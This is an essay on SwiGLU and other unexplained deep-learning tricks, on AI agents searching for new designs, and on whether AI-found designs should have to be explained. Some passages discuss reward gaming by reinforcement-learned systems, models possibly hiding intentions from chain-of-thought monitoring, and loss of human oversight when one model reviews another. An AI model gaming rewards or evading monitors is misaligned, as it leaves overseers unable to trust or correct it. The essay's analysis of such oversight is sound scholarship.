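# Unexplained tricks in deep learning and whether AI-found designs should have to be explained

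## Tricks, AI-found designs and what an explanation would have to contain

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic and adjust that arithmetic by learning from examples. People adopted many parts of these networks because they improved results, before anyone had an accepted explanation of why. Researchers call such parts tricks. Among the most widely used is SwiGLU, a layer inside most large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). AI systems now search for new parts, and some researchers want people to be able to explain the parts they find before anyone uses them. SwiGLU is a useful case for judging that demand because its inventor could not explain it and because an automated search found one of its components.

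### SwiGLU

Most language models use the Transformer, a design that alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers then work on each position separately. A feed-forward layer receives a list of numbers, *x*, that stands for one position. In its older form it multiplies *x* by a matrix of learned numbers, replaces every negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

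$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{ReLU}}(x) = \max(xW_1, 0)\,W_2$$

The middle step is an activation function called ReLU, a simple curve that the layer applies to each number separately. The two multiplications would be equivalent to one without a curve between them, and the extra matrix would add nothing.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing that middle step. SwiGLU multiplies *x* by two different matrices, *W* and *V*, which gives two lists of numbers. It bends the first list with a curve, Swish, and then multiplies the two lists together entry by entry, so that the first list acts as a gate that turns each entry of the second up or down. A last matrix finishes the job as before:

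$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

$$\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z \cdot \sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Swish almost equals its input when the input is large and positive, and is almost zero when the input is large and negative. In between, it dips a little below zero.

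The gated layer has three matrices where the old one had two, so comparing them at the same width would have unfairly favoured the gated layer. Shazeer cut the gated layer's width from 3,072 to 2,048 to make the number of learned values equal, and trained each version to fill in missing stretches of text. The score is log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

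| Layer | Middle step | Log-perplexity after full training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(*xW*₁, 0) | 1.677 |
| Swish alone | Swish(*xW*₁) | 1.683 |
| Bilinear | *xW* ⊗ *xV* | 1.648 |
| GEGLU | GELU(*xW*) ⊗ *xV* | 1.633 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(*xW*) ⊗ *xV* | 1.636 |

Swish by itself did slightly worse than ReLU. Multiplying two lists without a curve gave about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement. Adding Swish gave the rest, and using GELU, a similar curve that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, gave as much. These differences are unlikely to be luck. Shazeer also trained four shorter runs of each version, and in those SwiGLU beat ReLU by 0.053, while repeated runs of the same version varied by 0.010 or less. A year later, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reported the same pattern. The plain Transformer and the Swish-only version both finished with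 a loss of 1.865, and the SwiGLU version finished with 1.806.

Shazeer wrote that he had no explanation for the layers' success and jokingly credited it, "as all else, to divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood before offering its own explanation.

Model builders adopted SwiGLU without waiting for an explanation of why it works. By May 2024 it was the most widely used GLU variant in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). Alibaba used it in its Qwen3 models, while Google's Gemma models use the GELU version.

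### Where Swish came from

In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) used a program to search for a better activation function than ReLU. The program built candidates from about two dozen functions of one number, such as *x*², sin *x* and the sigmoid, and ten ways of combining a pair of numbers, such as adding or multiplying them. It tried every candidate when there were few possibilities. When there were about a trillion, a small neural network proposed candidates and was trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to propose ones that scored well. To score a candidate, the program put it into a small image-recognition network, trained that network for 10,000 steps, and measured its accuracy on pictures it had not trained on.

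A curve that does well in a small network may not do well in a large one, so the researchers tested eight of the best new curves in three larger networks. Six still performed well, including Swish. One of the failures, *x* · (sinh⁻¹ *x*)², dropped to 85.1% accuracy on a network where ReLU reached 93.8%. Simply replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another. For comparison, the researchers put the gain from a year of human work on one family of image networks at 1.3 points.

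Ramachandran and colleagues looked for reasons only afterwards. They found that many of the function's inputs fell in the curve's dip below zero, and took this as a sign that the dip matters. Their results also counted against an older explanation, that ReLU succeeds because its slope of exactly 1 for positive inputs lets training signals pass through many layers undiminished. Swish lacks that property and still did better. No one could have predicted from either observation that Swish alone would fail to improve Shazeer's text model three years later.

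The 2021 survey *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* lists Swish as the first activation function found by automated search. But Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had already proposed the same function by hand in February 2017, under the name SiLU, in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. They developed it from an earlier model of theirs that had performed well. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that the plain form of Swish, which is used in SwiGLU, is the same as SiLU.

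So an unexplained design with a machine-found part is already in wide use, but it is a weaker precedent than it sounds. Model builders could have made nearly the same layer without the search, using SiLU or GELU. The search also worked from a list of components that people had written, and one of the ten combining operations on that list, σ(*x*₁) · *x*₂, is essentially Swish. The result is also a curve that anyone can plot, while searches that produce hundreds of lines of code will give users something much harder to understand.

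### Terms

Swish counts as an *AI-found design*, meaning an architecture, algorithm or training method that an AI system or an automated search mainly proposed and selected. A network's *architecture* is its layers and the connections between them, and SwiGLU is a change to it. The *optimizer* is the rule that adjusts the network's learned numbers after each batch of examples. A *training recipe* is everything that determines how training goes: the data, the objective or reward, the optimizer, the schedule, and the order in which they come.

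An *ablation* removes or replaces one component and measures how the result changes. Shazeer's bilinear layer serves as an ablation of SwiGLU because it is the same layer with the Swish removed. *Empirical validation* means judging a design by its measured results on tests, with or without an explanation, which was all anyone had for SwiGLU in 2020. *Transfer* is whether a gain found on one model, dataset or scale also appears on another.

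*Chain of thought* is the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. It matters for safety because AI companies monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. *Deployment* means putting a design to real use, including use inside the company that made it. The definition covers internal use because, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, companies use their newest models internally first, and recent high-profile incidents involved models that the public could not yet use.

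### How AI agents search for designs

The 2017 search could only rearrange the pieces that its makers had given it. Today's searches use agents, which are language models that write and run programs and act on the results, so they can test any change that an agent can put into code. The cycle is otherwise much the same. An agent proposes a change, implements it, trains a small model with it, scores the model, and keeps or discards the change. Changes that survive many rounds become candidates for training at full scale.

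*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) introduces HypoExplore, a system that shows the cycle in some detail. A person supplies a general research direction. Agents then propose image-recognition networks, write the code, and train each network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The system keeps a family tree of every network so far and a list of hypotheses about what makes networks better, each with a confidence score. After each experiment, several agents examine the result from different angles and raise or lower the scores. The next proposals build on the updated records.

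The starting network got 18.91% of the pictures right, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Its best descendant reached 94.11%, about the same as the 93.8% that Ramachandran and colleagues measured for a much deeper ReLU network in 2017, though HypoExplore was looking for lightweight networks. Its designs also worked on two harder picture sets. The confidence scores for its hypotheses became better at predicting results as evidence built up, and lessons from one branch of the family tree helped in others. An AI-found design can therefore come with a written account of why it works, which SwiGLU did not have. That account may still be wrong, since a hypothesis can predict results well and be mistaken about the cause.

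Others run the same kind of cycle on language models. Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, in which agents run training experiments on a small language model with a single graphics processor. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) builds on his prototype to search for architectures. Bodkin and colleagues note that open projects of this type already complete whole research loops with no human review of the intermediate products.

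With small models, testing an idea takes only one short training run. The biggest risk comes at the end, because a gain on a small model may vanish or reverse on a large one, as two of the eight curves did in 2017. At OpenAI, people still control this last step. In a company post that Kahn quotes, OpenAI wrote that its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

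### How much of AI research is automated

The companies publish figures for AI research as a whole, but not separately for the search for designs. The most detailed figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work. The share was below 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures.

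Anthropic took the term "leads" from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Anthropic placed more than 90% of its work at level 3 or above and none at level 5. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the definition of "leads" does not require the person to understand what they approve.

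The 26% figure deserves some caution. IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A Claude model was therefore grading Claude, on a scale that Epoch AI itself calls quite subjective. A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of grading, but the exact number could easily be wrong.

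OpenAI measures effort instead, and Kahn reports that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning. On this evidence, agents at OpenAI were carrying out much of the experimental work but doing little to plan the research programme.

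Staff of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied for 11 weeks whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks.

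None of these figures is a count of AI-found designs in finished models, and outsiders would struggle to make one. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Such a redaction would cover a new architecture or training method that works.

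### Three levels of explanation

People who ask for an explanation of a design may want a *description* of what it computes, an *account of the benefit* (why it improves results), or an *account of the side effects* (what else it changes).

The formula above describes SwiGLU completely, and a programmer can check in a minute that a piece of code matches it. A long program written by an agent is harder to describe, but doing so still means reading and testing code, which people know how to do.

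Model builders adopted the layer without an explanation of why it helped. Shazeer's comparisons show that most of the gain comes from multiplying two lists and a smaller part from the curve. Builders therefore know what to keep, but not why the multiplication helps a network predict text or when it would stop helping.

Side effects got the least attention. Shazeer measured prediction and performance on language tasks and remarked that the layers had no apparent computational drawbacks, but his tests did not cover other consequences. One emerged in August 2026, when *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) studied how to recover a layer's learned numbers by feeding it chosen inputs and examining its outputs. Earlier mathematical work on such attacks covered the older kind of layer, so the product of two lists in SwiGLU needs a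 different method. The practical stakes look modest because the attack applies to a layer in isolation. Still, a change meant to improve prediction also altered how an attacker would go about copying the model, which prediction scores could not have shown.

People may be able to explain a design at one of the three levels but not another, so a rule has to specify which level it requires. A *legibility requirement* bars anyone from using a design until the responsible people can explain it to a stated level. Bodkin and colleagues propose one in the form of an oral examination, in which auditors question the staff behind a piece of research. The staff must know the architecture, code and research process thoroughly, but they need not explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. Shazeer would probably have passed in 2020, as he knew exactly what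 his layer computed and how he had tested it. A rule requiring an explanation of the benefit would have kept SwiGLU out of use for about six years. A rule about side effects is harder to apply to this case, because somebody would first have to decide which ones matter.

Three positions have emerged on whether AI-found designs should have to be explained. The *parity view* is that they should meet the same standard of evidence as human designs. The *higher-standard view* is that they should meet a higher one. The *graded view* is that a design should have to be understood only where safety depends on understanding it, whether a person or a machine found it.

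## The case that demanding explanations would be a double standard

People often cannot explain how they reached a decision, yet others trust them with important ones. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) start from this fact in the best-known argument for the parity view. Their paper, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, discusses software that helps to decide who gets a loan, bail or parole. Some critics wanted to keep such software out of use until it could explain its decisions. In 2018, for example, a committee of the UK's House of Lords concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues replied that human decision-makers in the same fields could not pass that test either.

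### From decisions to designs

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, disagrees with the argument but gives a clear outline of it. In plain words it runs:

1. AI systems that make decisions are at least as transparent as people who make decisions.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to insist that they become more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to insist that they become more transparent.

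A good deal of evidence supports the claim about people. A researcher quoted by Zerilli and colleagues says that human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant, so a well-dressed person has a better chance of a loan. Judges have to give reasons, but a judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then search the precedents for a justification. A review of psychological research found that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. People can offer a short account of which factors mattered most, and so can software. For example, it can list what counted for and against a driver who wanted cheap insurance, without anyone tracing the calculation through the network.

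The argument moves from equal transparency to equal treatment on the principle that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what is deciding. Zerilli and colleagues use this principle to answer the objection that programs need a stricter standard because one program can make decisions about millions of people. They point out that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that anyone with that much influence should face a stricter standard. They are less convincing on the objection that nobody can punish a machine. They reply that punishment exists to correct bad incentives, and machines have none. But reinforcement learning trains systems with rewards, and those systems can learn to earn the rewards in ways nobody wanted.

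The same argument for designs would run:

1. People can explain AI-found designs at least as well as they can explain the human designs already in use.
2. If they can, it is a mistake to require explanations of AI-found designs alone.
3. So it is a mistake to require explanations of AI-found designs alone.

SwiGLU makes the opening claim plausible because it shows how little explanation engineers have accepted for a human design. But an argument about explaining decisions doesn't automatically apply to designs. Zerilli and colleagues argue that everyday reasons are enough for a person who has been refused a loan, and that the inner workings of the software would only confuse matters. Engineers choosing a layer for a model, however, have to judge its inner workings. The case for a low standard must therefore rest on what engineers have accepted in the past, not on what a loan applicant needs.

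The argument is stronger for designs than for judges' decisions in another respect. Nobody can read the causes of a decision in a judge's brain, but anyone with access to a written design can inspect it, whether a person or an AI produced it. People can then check how well they can explain each design, and a long program written by an agent may be harder to explain than a simple curve.

Zerilli and colleagues concede that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people. They saw no similar case for a stricter standard of explanation, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that software could be more transparent than people. Agents that search for designs may be an exception, since a system such as HypoExplore keeps fuller records than most human researchers do. A company could reasonably ask for such records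 from agents even if it had never managed to get them from its staff, although a complete history of what an agent tried does not explain why the winning design works.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine has long accepted treatments without knowing how they work, even though the stakes are higher. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, although why it works remains uncertain. Metformin, a treatment for type 2 diabetes, entered clinical trials in the 1980s, and how it works is still unclear, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a review of methods for working out how drugs act. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a known mechanism if a drug is safe and has some effect. Some philosophers conclude that medical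 AI should have to meet only the standard of evidence that applies to other treatments. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this a consistency argument.

Drugs without a known mechanism are less common than the argument may suggest. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, started from the widely quoted estimates that 7% of approved drugs have no known target (the molecule in the body through which a drug acts) and up to 18% have no well-defined mechanism. They used software to predict targets from chemical similarity, then searched the literature for confirmation. Most of the missing targets were in published work that the databases had overlooked. Only 13 FDA-approved drugs, about 1% of those examined, still had no known target. In a later and broader count, *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets*,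 Santos, Ursu and colleagues (2016) assigned targets to 1,578 of roughly 1,670 drugs, leaving about 5% without one.

Some new drugs also work in ways that are unclear. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs (8.4%) that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023. For the European Medicines Agency, the figure was 12 of 424 (2.8%). They think the gap suggests that the FDA is more willing to accept treatments that nobody fully understands.

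These counts measure slightly different things, and a known target is only part of an explanation. A doctor can know which protein a drug binds to without knowing why the binding relieves depression. Regulators do approve drugs with no accepted mechanism, so the precedent is real, but these are probably fewer than a tenth of drugs.

Regulators can approve a drug without knowing its mechanism because trials test whether it works and record its harms. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a large enough difference between the groups was very likely caused by the drug. Many drugs fail this kind of testing. Roughly nine in ten that enter development never reach approval, even though their developers usually had a theory of why they should work. Mistaken theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing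 as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials eventually showed that this belief was false. Anyone who demands an explanation before use should worry that a convincing but mistaken one can keep a bad practice going.

Trials miss some harms, and regulators rely on surveillance after approval to find them. Drug Discovery Trends' *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval* reports three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and 59 safety communications to doctors. The median delay between approval and action was 4.2 years. Two of the withdrawn drugs carried cardiovascular risks, and the third increased the risk of a rare, fatal brain infection.

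The comparison with AI is therefore mixed. Tests of a new layer are better controlled than drug trials, because researchers can train two networks that differ only in that layer and repeat the experiment as often as they can afford, while no two groups of patients are identical. But this helps mainly with measuring benefits. AI has no monitoring for side effects as well established as drug surveillance, and a problem that took four years to appear would probably outlast the model in which it began, because developers reuse successful layers in later models.

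Medicine also gives explanations some weight. According to the same review that discusses metformin, developers may shorten or skip the middle phase of human testing when they understand a drug's mechanism well. An equivalent rule for AI would let developers use an unexplained design if they tested it more heavily. This rule would treat human and machine inventions alike and give researchers a practical reason to look for explanations.

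### Trust that rests on a record

The examples from medicine show that people do trust things they cannot explain. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) answer the question of whether such trust is justified for computer simulations. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, in which a process is *epistemically opaque* to someone who does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result, and *essentially* opaque if no human could know them. A programmer who understands a computer's circuits could justify every step by which it prints a greeting, but nobody has the time or memory to do the same for a large simulation. If scientists must check every step to be justified in believing a result, they are not justified in believing most simulations.

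Durán and Formanek reject that requirement. Their alternative, *computational reliabilism*, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. In their view, a scientist may trust a simulation without following how it works, given good evidence that simulations made this way tend to be right. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence, and each has a counterpart in the search for designs.

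| Source of evidence | For a simulation | For an AI-found design |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves its equations correctly and matches measurements | Check that the code does what its description states, then test the trained model on new data |
| Robustness analysis | See whether the result survives changes in the assumptions | Repeat the comparison with other model sizes, data and random starting points |
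| History of success and failure | Count how often similar simulations were right | Count how often the search's earlier designs held up at full scale |
| Expert knowledge | Ask specialists whether the result makes sense | Ask researchers whether the gain and the tests are believable |

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies the theory to AI in medicine, and Durán later extended it to algorithms in general in *Beyond transparency* (2025). The theory suits the parity view well because none of the four sources depends on whether a person or a machine did the work, or requires an account of why a design improves results.

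But reliabilism requires a track record, and AI searches often have a short one. Ramachandran and colleagues retested eight curves in larger networks, and six succeeded. Even if those eight were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%. With today's agents, a company that replaces the underlying language model also changes the process whose reliability it was measuring. Reliabilism therefore supports equal treatment much more strongly for a search with a long public record than for a new agent whose failures only its owner has seen.

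### The same formula, and models that nobody understands

A rule that demanded explanations only of AI-found designs would have barred Swish but allowed SiLU, the identical curve that people had worked out by hand, even though any evidence that the curve is safe or useful applies to both.

Such a rule would also be hard to enforce. When people and agents work together as closely as they now do at Anthropic, it would often be unclear who found a design, and a company could avoid the rule by crediting an employee.

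How a design was found can still indicate how far to trust its test scores. A search that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the best scorer will tend to pick one whose score was partly luck. The design should then be tested again under conditions that played no part in the selection, such as the larger networks that Ramachandran and colleagues used. The same is true when a person tries a thousand variants by hand. A sensible rule would therefore take into account how many candidates were tried, whether by a person or a machine.

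Supporters of parity can also point out that people do not fully understand the models themselves. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step many times, using enormous computing power, and produce a system whose overall behaviour cannot be described in a way that people fully understand. Researchers can explain small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists can explain small parts of a brain. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments and admits that their results sometimes surprise the company. He writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models will generalise, meaning how they will behave in situations unlike their training, and he doubts that people will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

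Demanding an explanation for one layer can look arbitrary, because even a complete theory of SwiGLU would not explain the billions of learned parameters that determine what the model does. Developers who release such models already accept far more ignorance than one new unexplained layer would add.

But Pachocki's essay is awkward support for this argument, because he does not think the present level of ignorance is safe. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he wants companies to scale only as far as their confidence in safety allows. Without a theory, OpenAI is counting mainly on reading the model's chain of thought. The company tries not to train that text directly, so that training does not directly reward a model for hiding its intentions there, but Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less dependable.

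Accepting models that nobody can fully explain does not make every further unknown harmless, particularly if a new design interferes with the tools developers use to cope with not understanding the model. It may also be feasible to explain a layer when explaining the whole model is not. The comparison with whole models is a good reply to someone who wants layers explained in order to understand the model, but a weaker reply to someone who wants to know whether a particular layer would make the model harder to monitor.

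### Whether human practice was good enough

All these arguments compare AI-found designs with human practice so far, and people in the field have disagreed sharply about whether that practice was acceptable. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. He credited alchemists with achievements such as advances in metallurgy and glass-making, but noted that they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services, but wanted systems that affect health care or public debate to rest on rigorous knowledge.

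Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, replied online that it was wrong to criticise a very successful field because theory had not yet caught up with practice. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, and his examples included the telescope and the steam engine. He added that researchers had already abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because they were too attached to theory, despite good evidence that the networks worked.

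LeCun was right that a field that insisted on theory first might have gone without deep learning. His examples are less helpful on safety, since steam boilers exploded and killed people while engineers were still learning how to build them. Rahimi tied the rigour he asked for to what a system is used for, much as Zerilli and colleagues tie transparency to the stakes. Language models have since moved into uses where he wanted more rigour. Pachocki, for example, mentions OpenAI's heavy investment in ChatGPT's ability to give health information. If Rahimi was right about such uses, then the standards by which researchers accepted SwiGLU were too lax, and equal treatment would mean asking more of human inventors as well.

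The parity argument therefore proves only that if two designs have the same formula, test results and uses, and their inventors selected them in the same way, the fact that a machine found one of them is no reason to demand more evidence for it. A company could treat them equally by requiring explanations of both or of neither. Anyone who wants a stricter rule for AI-found designs has to point to some other difference that usually comes with them. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in two kinds of situation.

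## The case for holding AI-found designs to a higher standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh open their case for a higher standard with the October 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had misreported the angle of the aircraft, and a control program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Zerilli and colleagues think software's decisions should be explained the way people explain their own, with everyday reasons. In this case, the explanation would be that MCAS "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That describes the behaviour fairly but would not help anyone prevent another crash, because engineers needed to know that the program relied on a single sensor.

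### Arguments about decisions, applied to designs

Günther and Kasirzadeh build on this example to argue that software in general should, by default, meet a higher standard of explanation than people. They reason that people should make important decisions as transparent as they reasonably can. People can examine a program's structure in much more detail than a brain's, and they can change it, so they bear more responsibility for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh make an exception where the higher standard would do too much harm, for instance by keeping a powerful system out of a field where it could bring a breakthrough.

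Much of this argument fails when applied to designs. It depends on the contrast between a program and a brain, but a layer that Shazeer wrote and a layer that an agent wrote are both formulas on a page. If being easy to inspect is a reason to explain one, it is a reason to explain both. People also wrote MCAS. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Boeing expanded the program's authority during development and made it depend on one sensor, while Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. A full description of the program would have been enough to reveal the weakness, so the crash is a good reason for outsiders to read a design closely before anyone uses it, whoever wrote it.

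Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks have no everyday reasons to give. They imagine an image classifier that decides whether a picture contains a dog partly by computing this quantity from the colours of its pixels:

$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

No ordinary word describes a network's real grounds for its output. A second program could offer an approximate explanation in plain language, but nobody could check that it matched those grounds, so people have to explain how the network is built instead. The agents that search for designs are also networks, which is a reason to be wary of the hypotheses they write down. It is a weaker reason to doubt the designs, because a researcher can test a new layer by training a model with and without it, regardless of what the agent wrote.

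The philosopher Uwe Peters, also writing in 2022, defends the reasons that people give. Critics often cite an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, were handed the other photograph by sleight of hand, and then explained a choice they had not made. Peters points to follow-up studies in which participants later kept choosing the face they had defended. In a similar experiment on policy statements, the altered opinions persisted a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for them. He concludes that giving a reason commits a person to acting on it, partly because others criticise inconsistency. A program that explains a separate black box has no such influence over it. If the program's explanation is the prisoner's age when the box relies on ethnicity, the explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices.

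A layer computes the same thing whatever reason its inventor gives, so Peters's argument can only apply to the people or agents who choose layers. A researcher who accepts one layer because it won a comparison at equal size will face questions if she accepts the next without such a comparison. An agent's stated reasons can similarly affect its later choices, as when HypoExplore's recorded hypotheses guide its proposals. Peters adds that experts' hunches often began as explicit rules, learned in training and practised until they became automatic. Researchers' taste in architectures probably developed in much the same way, though language models have also learned from what those researchers wrote. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines, and that is too weak to support a general rule about designs.

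Hill disputes a different step, the claim that equal transparency calls for equal treatment. He grants that people may be as opaque as machines, but argues that a machine's opacity could hide greater dangers. Human thinking is stable and similar from person to person, while AI systems change quickly and learn from different data towards different goals. Some theorists fear that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips as a strange way of carrying out its instructions, which no person would decide to do. Hill also argues that people are prejudiced in predictable ways, whereas a machine may develop new prejudices that are harder to detect.

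This argument applies to designs better than the others do. Engineers have decades of experience with how human-made layers fail, but little with how a thousand-line program written by an agent might fail. The argument does not cover every AI-found design, since Swish is no more mysterious than the identical, human-designed SiLU. To use it, supporters of a higher standard need to show that hidden faults are more likely, or harder to catch, when agents search. They can point to several differences besides the lucky scores that any large search tends to select.

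### Speed and secrecy

SwiGLU took about four years to spread through the field. In those years many groups trained models that used it, with their own code and data, and any of them might have noticed a problem. A design that an agent finds inside a company may skip this stage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the goal of much AI research as getting an improvement into one of the company's core models. It also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although available computing power had grown too.

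Companies have a commercial reason to keep such designs secret. Willison (2026) transcribed parts of a video that Anthropic made for investors in November about its search for "compute multipliers", discoveries that reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The gains multiply, so two fourfold multipliers would cut 100 units of computing power to about 6. Anthropic calls these discoveries a competitive advantage that is hard to replicate, and expects Claude to make them entirely by itself in future. If each discovery builds on earlier ones, removing a faulty one could mean retesting everything that came after it.

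Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one of the company's own experiments, which shows the risk of adopting an AI-found method too quickly. AI agents worked on the problem of using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so anyone who had put the method straight into a large training run would have gained less than the experiment suggested.

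Supporters of equal standards can reply that a company can also rush a secret human idea into a training run, and that people still decide what goes into the run. According to Globaia's summary of METR's work at Anthropic, METR's evaluators found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. That limits the danger for now, but it may not last, and a manager's approval does not replace years of use by outsiders. The natural remedy is to introduce designs more slowly and have the tests repeated independently, which would help whether or not anyone could explain the design.

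### Knowledge that nobody keeps

An engineer who wanted to use SwiGLU in 2020 could have asked Shazeer what else he had tried and which runs had behaved oddly. Inventors know many such things that never reach a paper. When agents do the work, there may be no one to ask. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that people are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of model-driven research, and that he himself barely looks at raw code. A colleague who posts as roon said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Anthropic quoted an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

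Some measurements are consistent with these individual remarks. Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Fewer comments do not prove less understanding, since cleaner code needs fewer. Company projects may also differ from public ones. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues also discuss, provide stronger evidence. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they did not save a significant amount of time.

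Human knowledge gets lost as well, because inventors forget things and change jobs. Most companies that adopted SwiGLU presumably never asked Shazeer anything. An agent's transcript can preserve every failed run, but somebody has to read it. Questioning the agent is a poor substitute, because a new copy of the model has to reconstruct what happened from the same records. Comments fell on code changes both with and without signs of AI authorship, which suggests that volume and haste are also to blame, though AI probably wrote some of the changes that showed no sign of it. A company could test directly for lost knowledge by questioning the staff who accepted the work, as in the oral examinations that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

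### When one model does every job

A reviewer is most useful when they make different mistakes from the author. Suppose that each of them misses a share *p* of serious flaws. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each misses 10% and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of flaws get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 5.5%. With identical blind spots it is the full 10%, and the review has achieved nothing.

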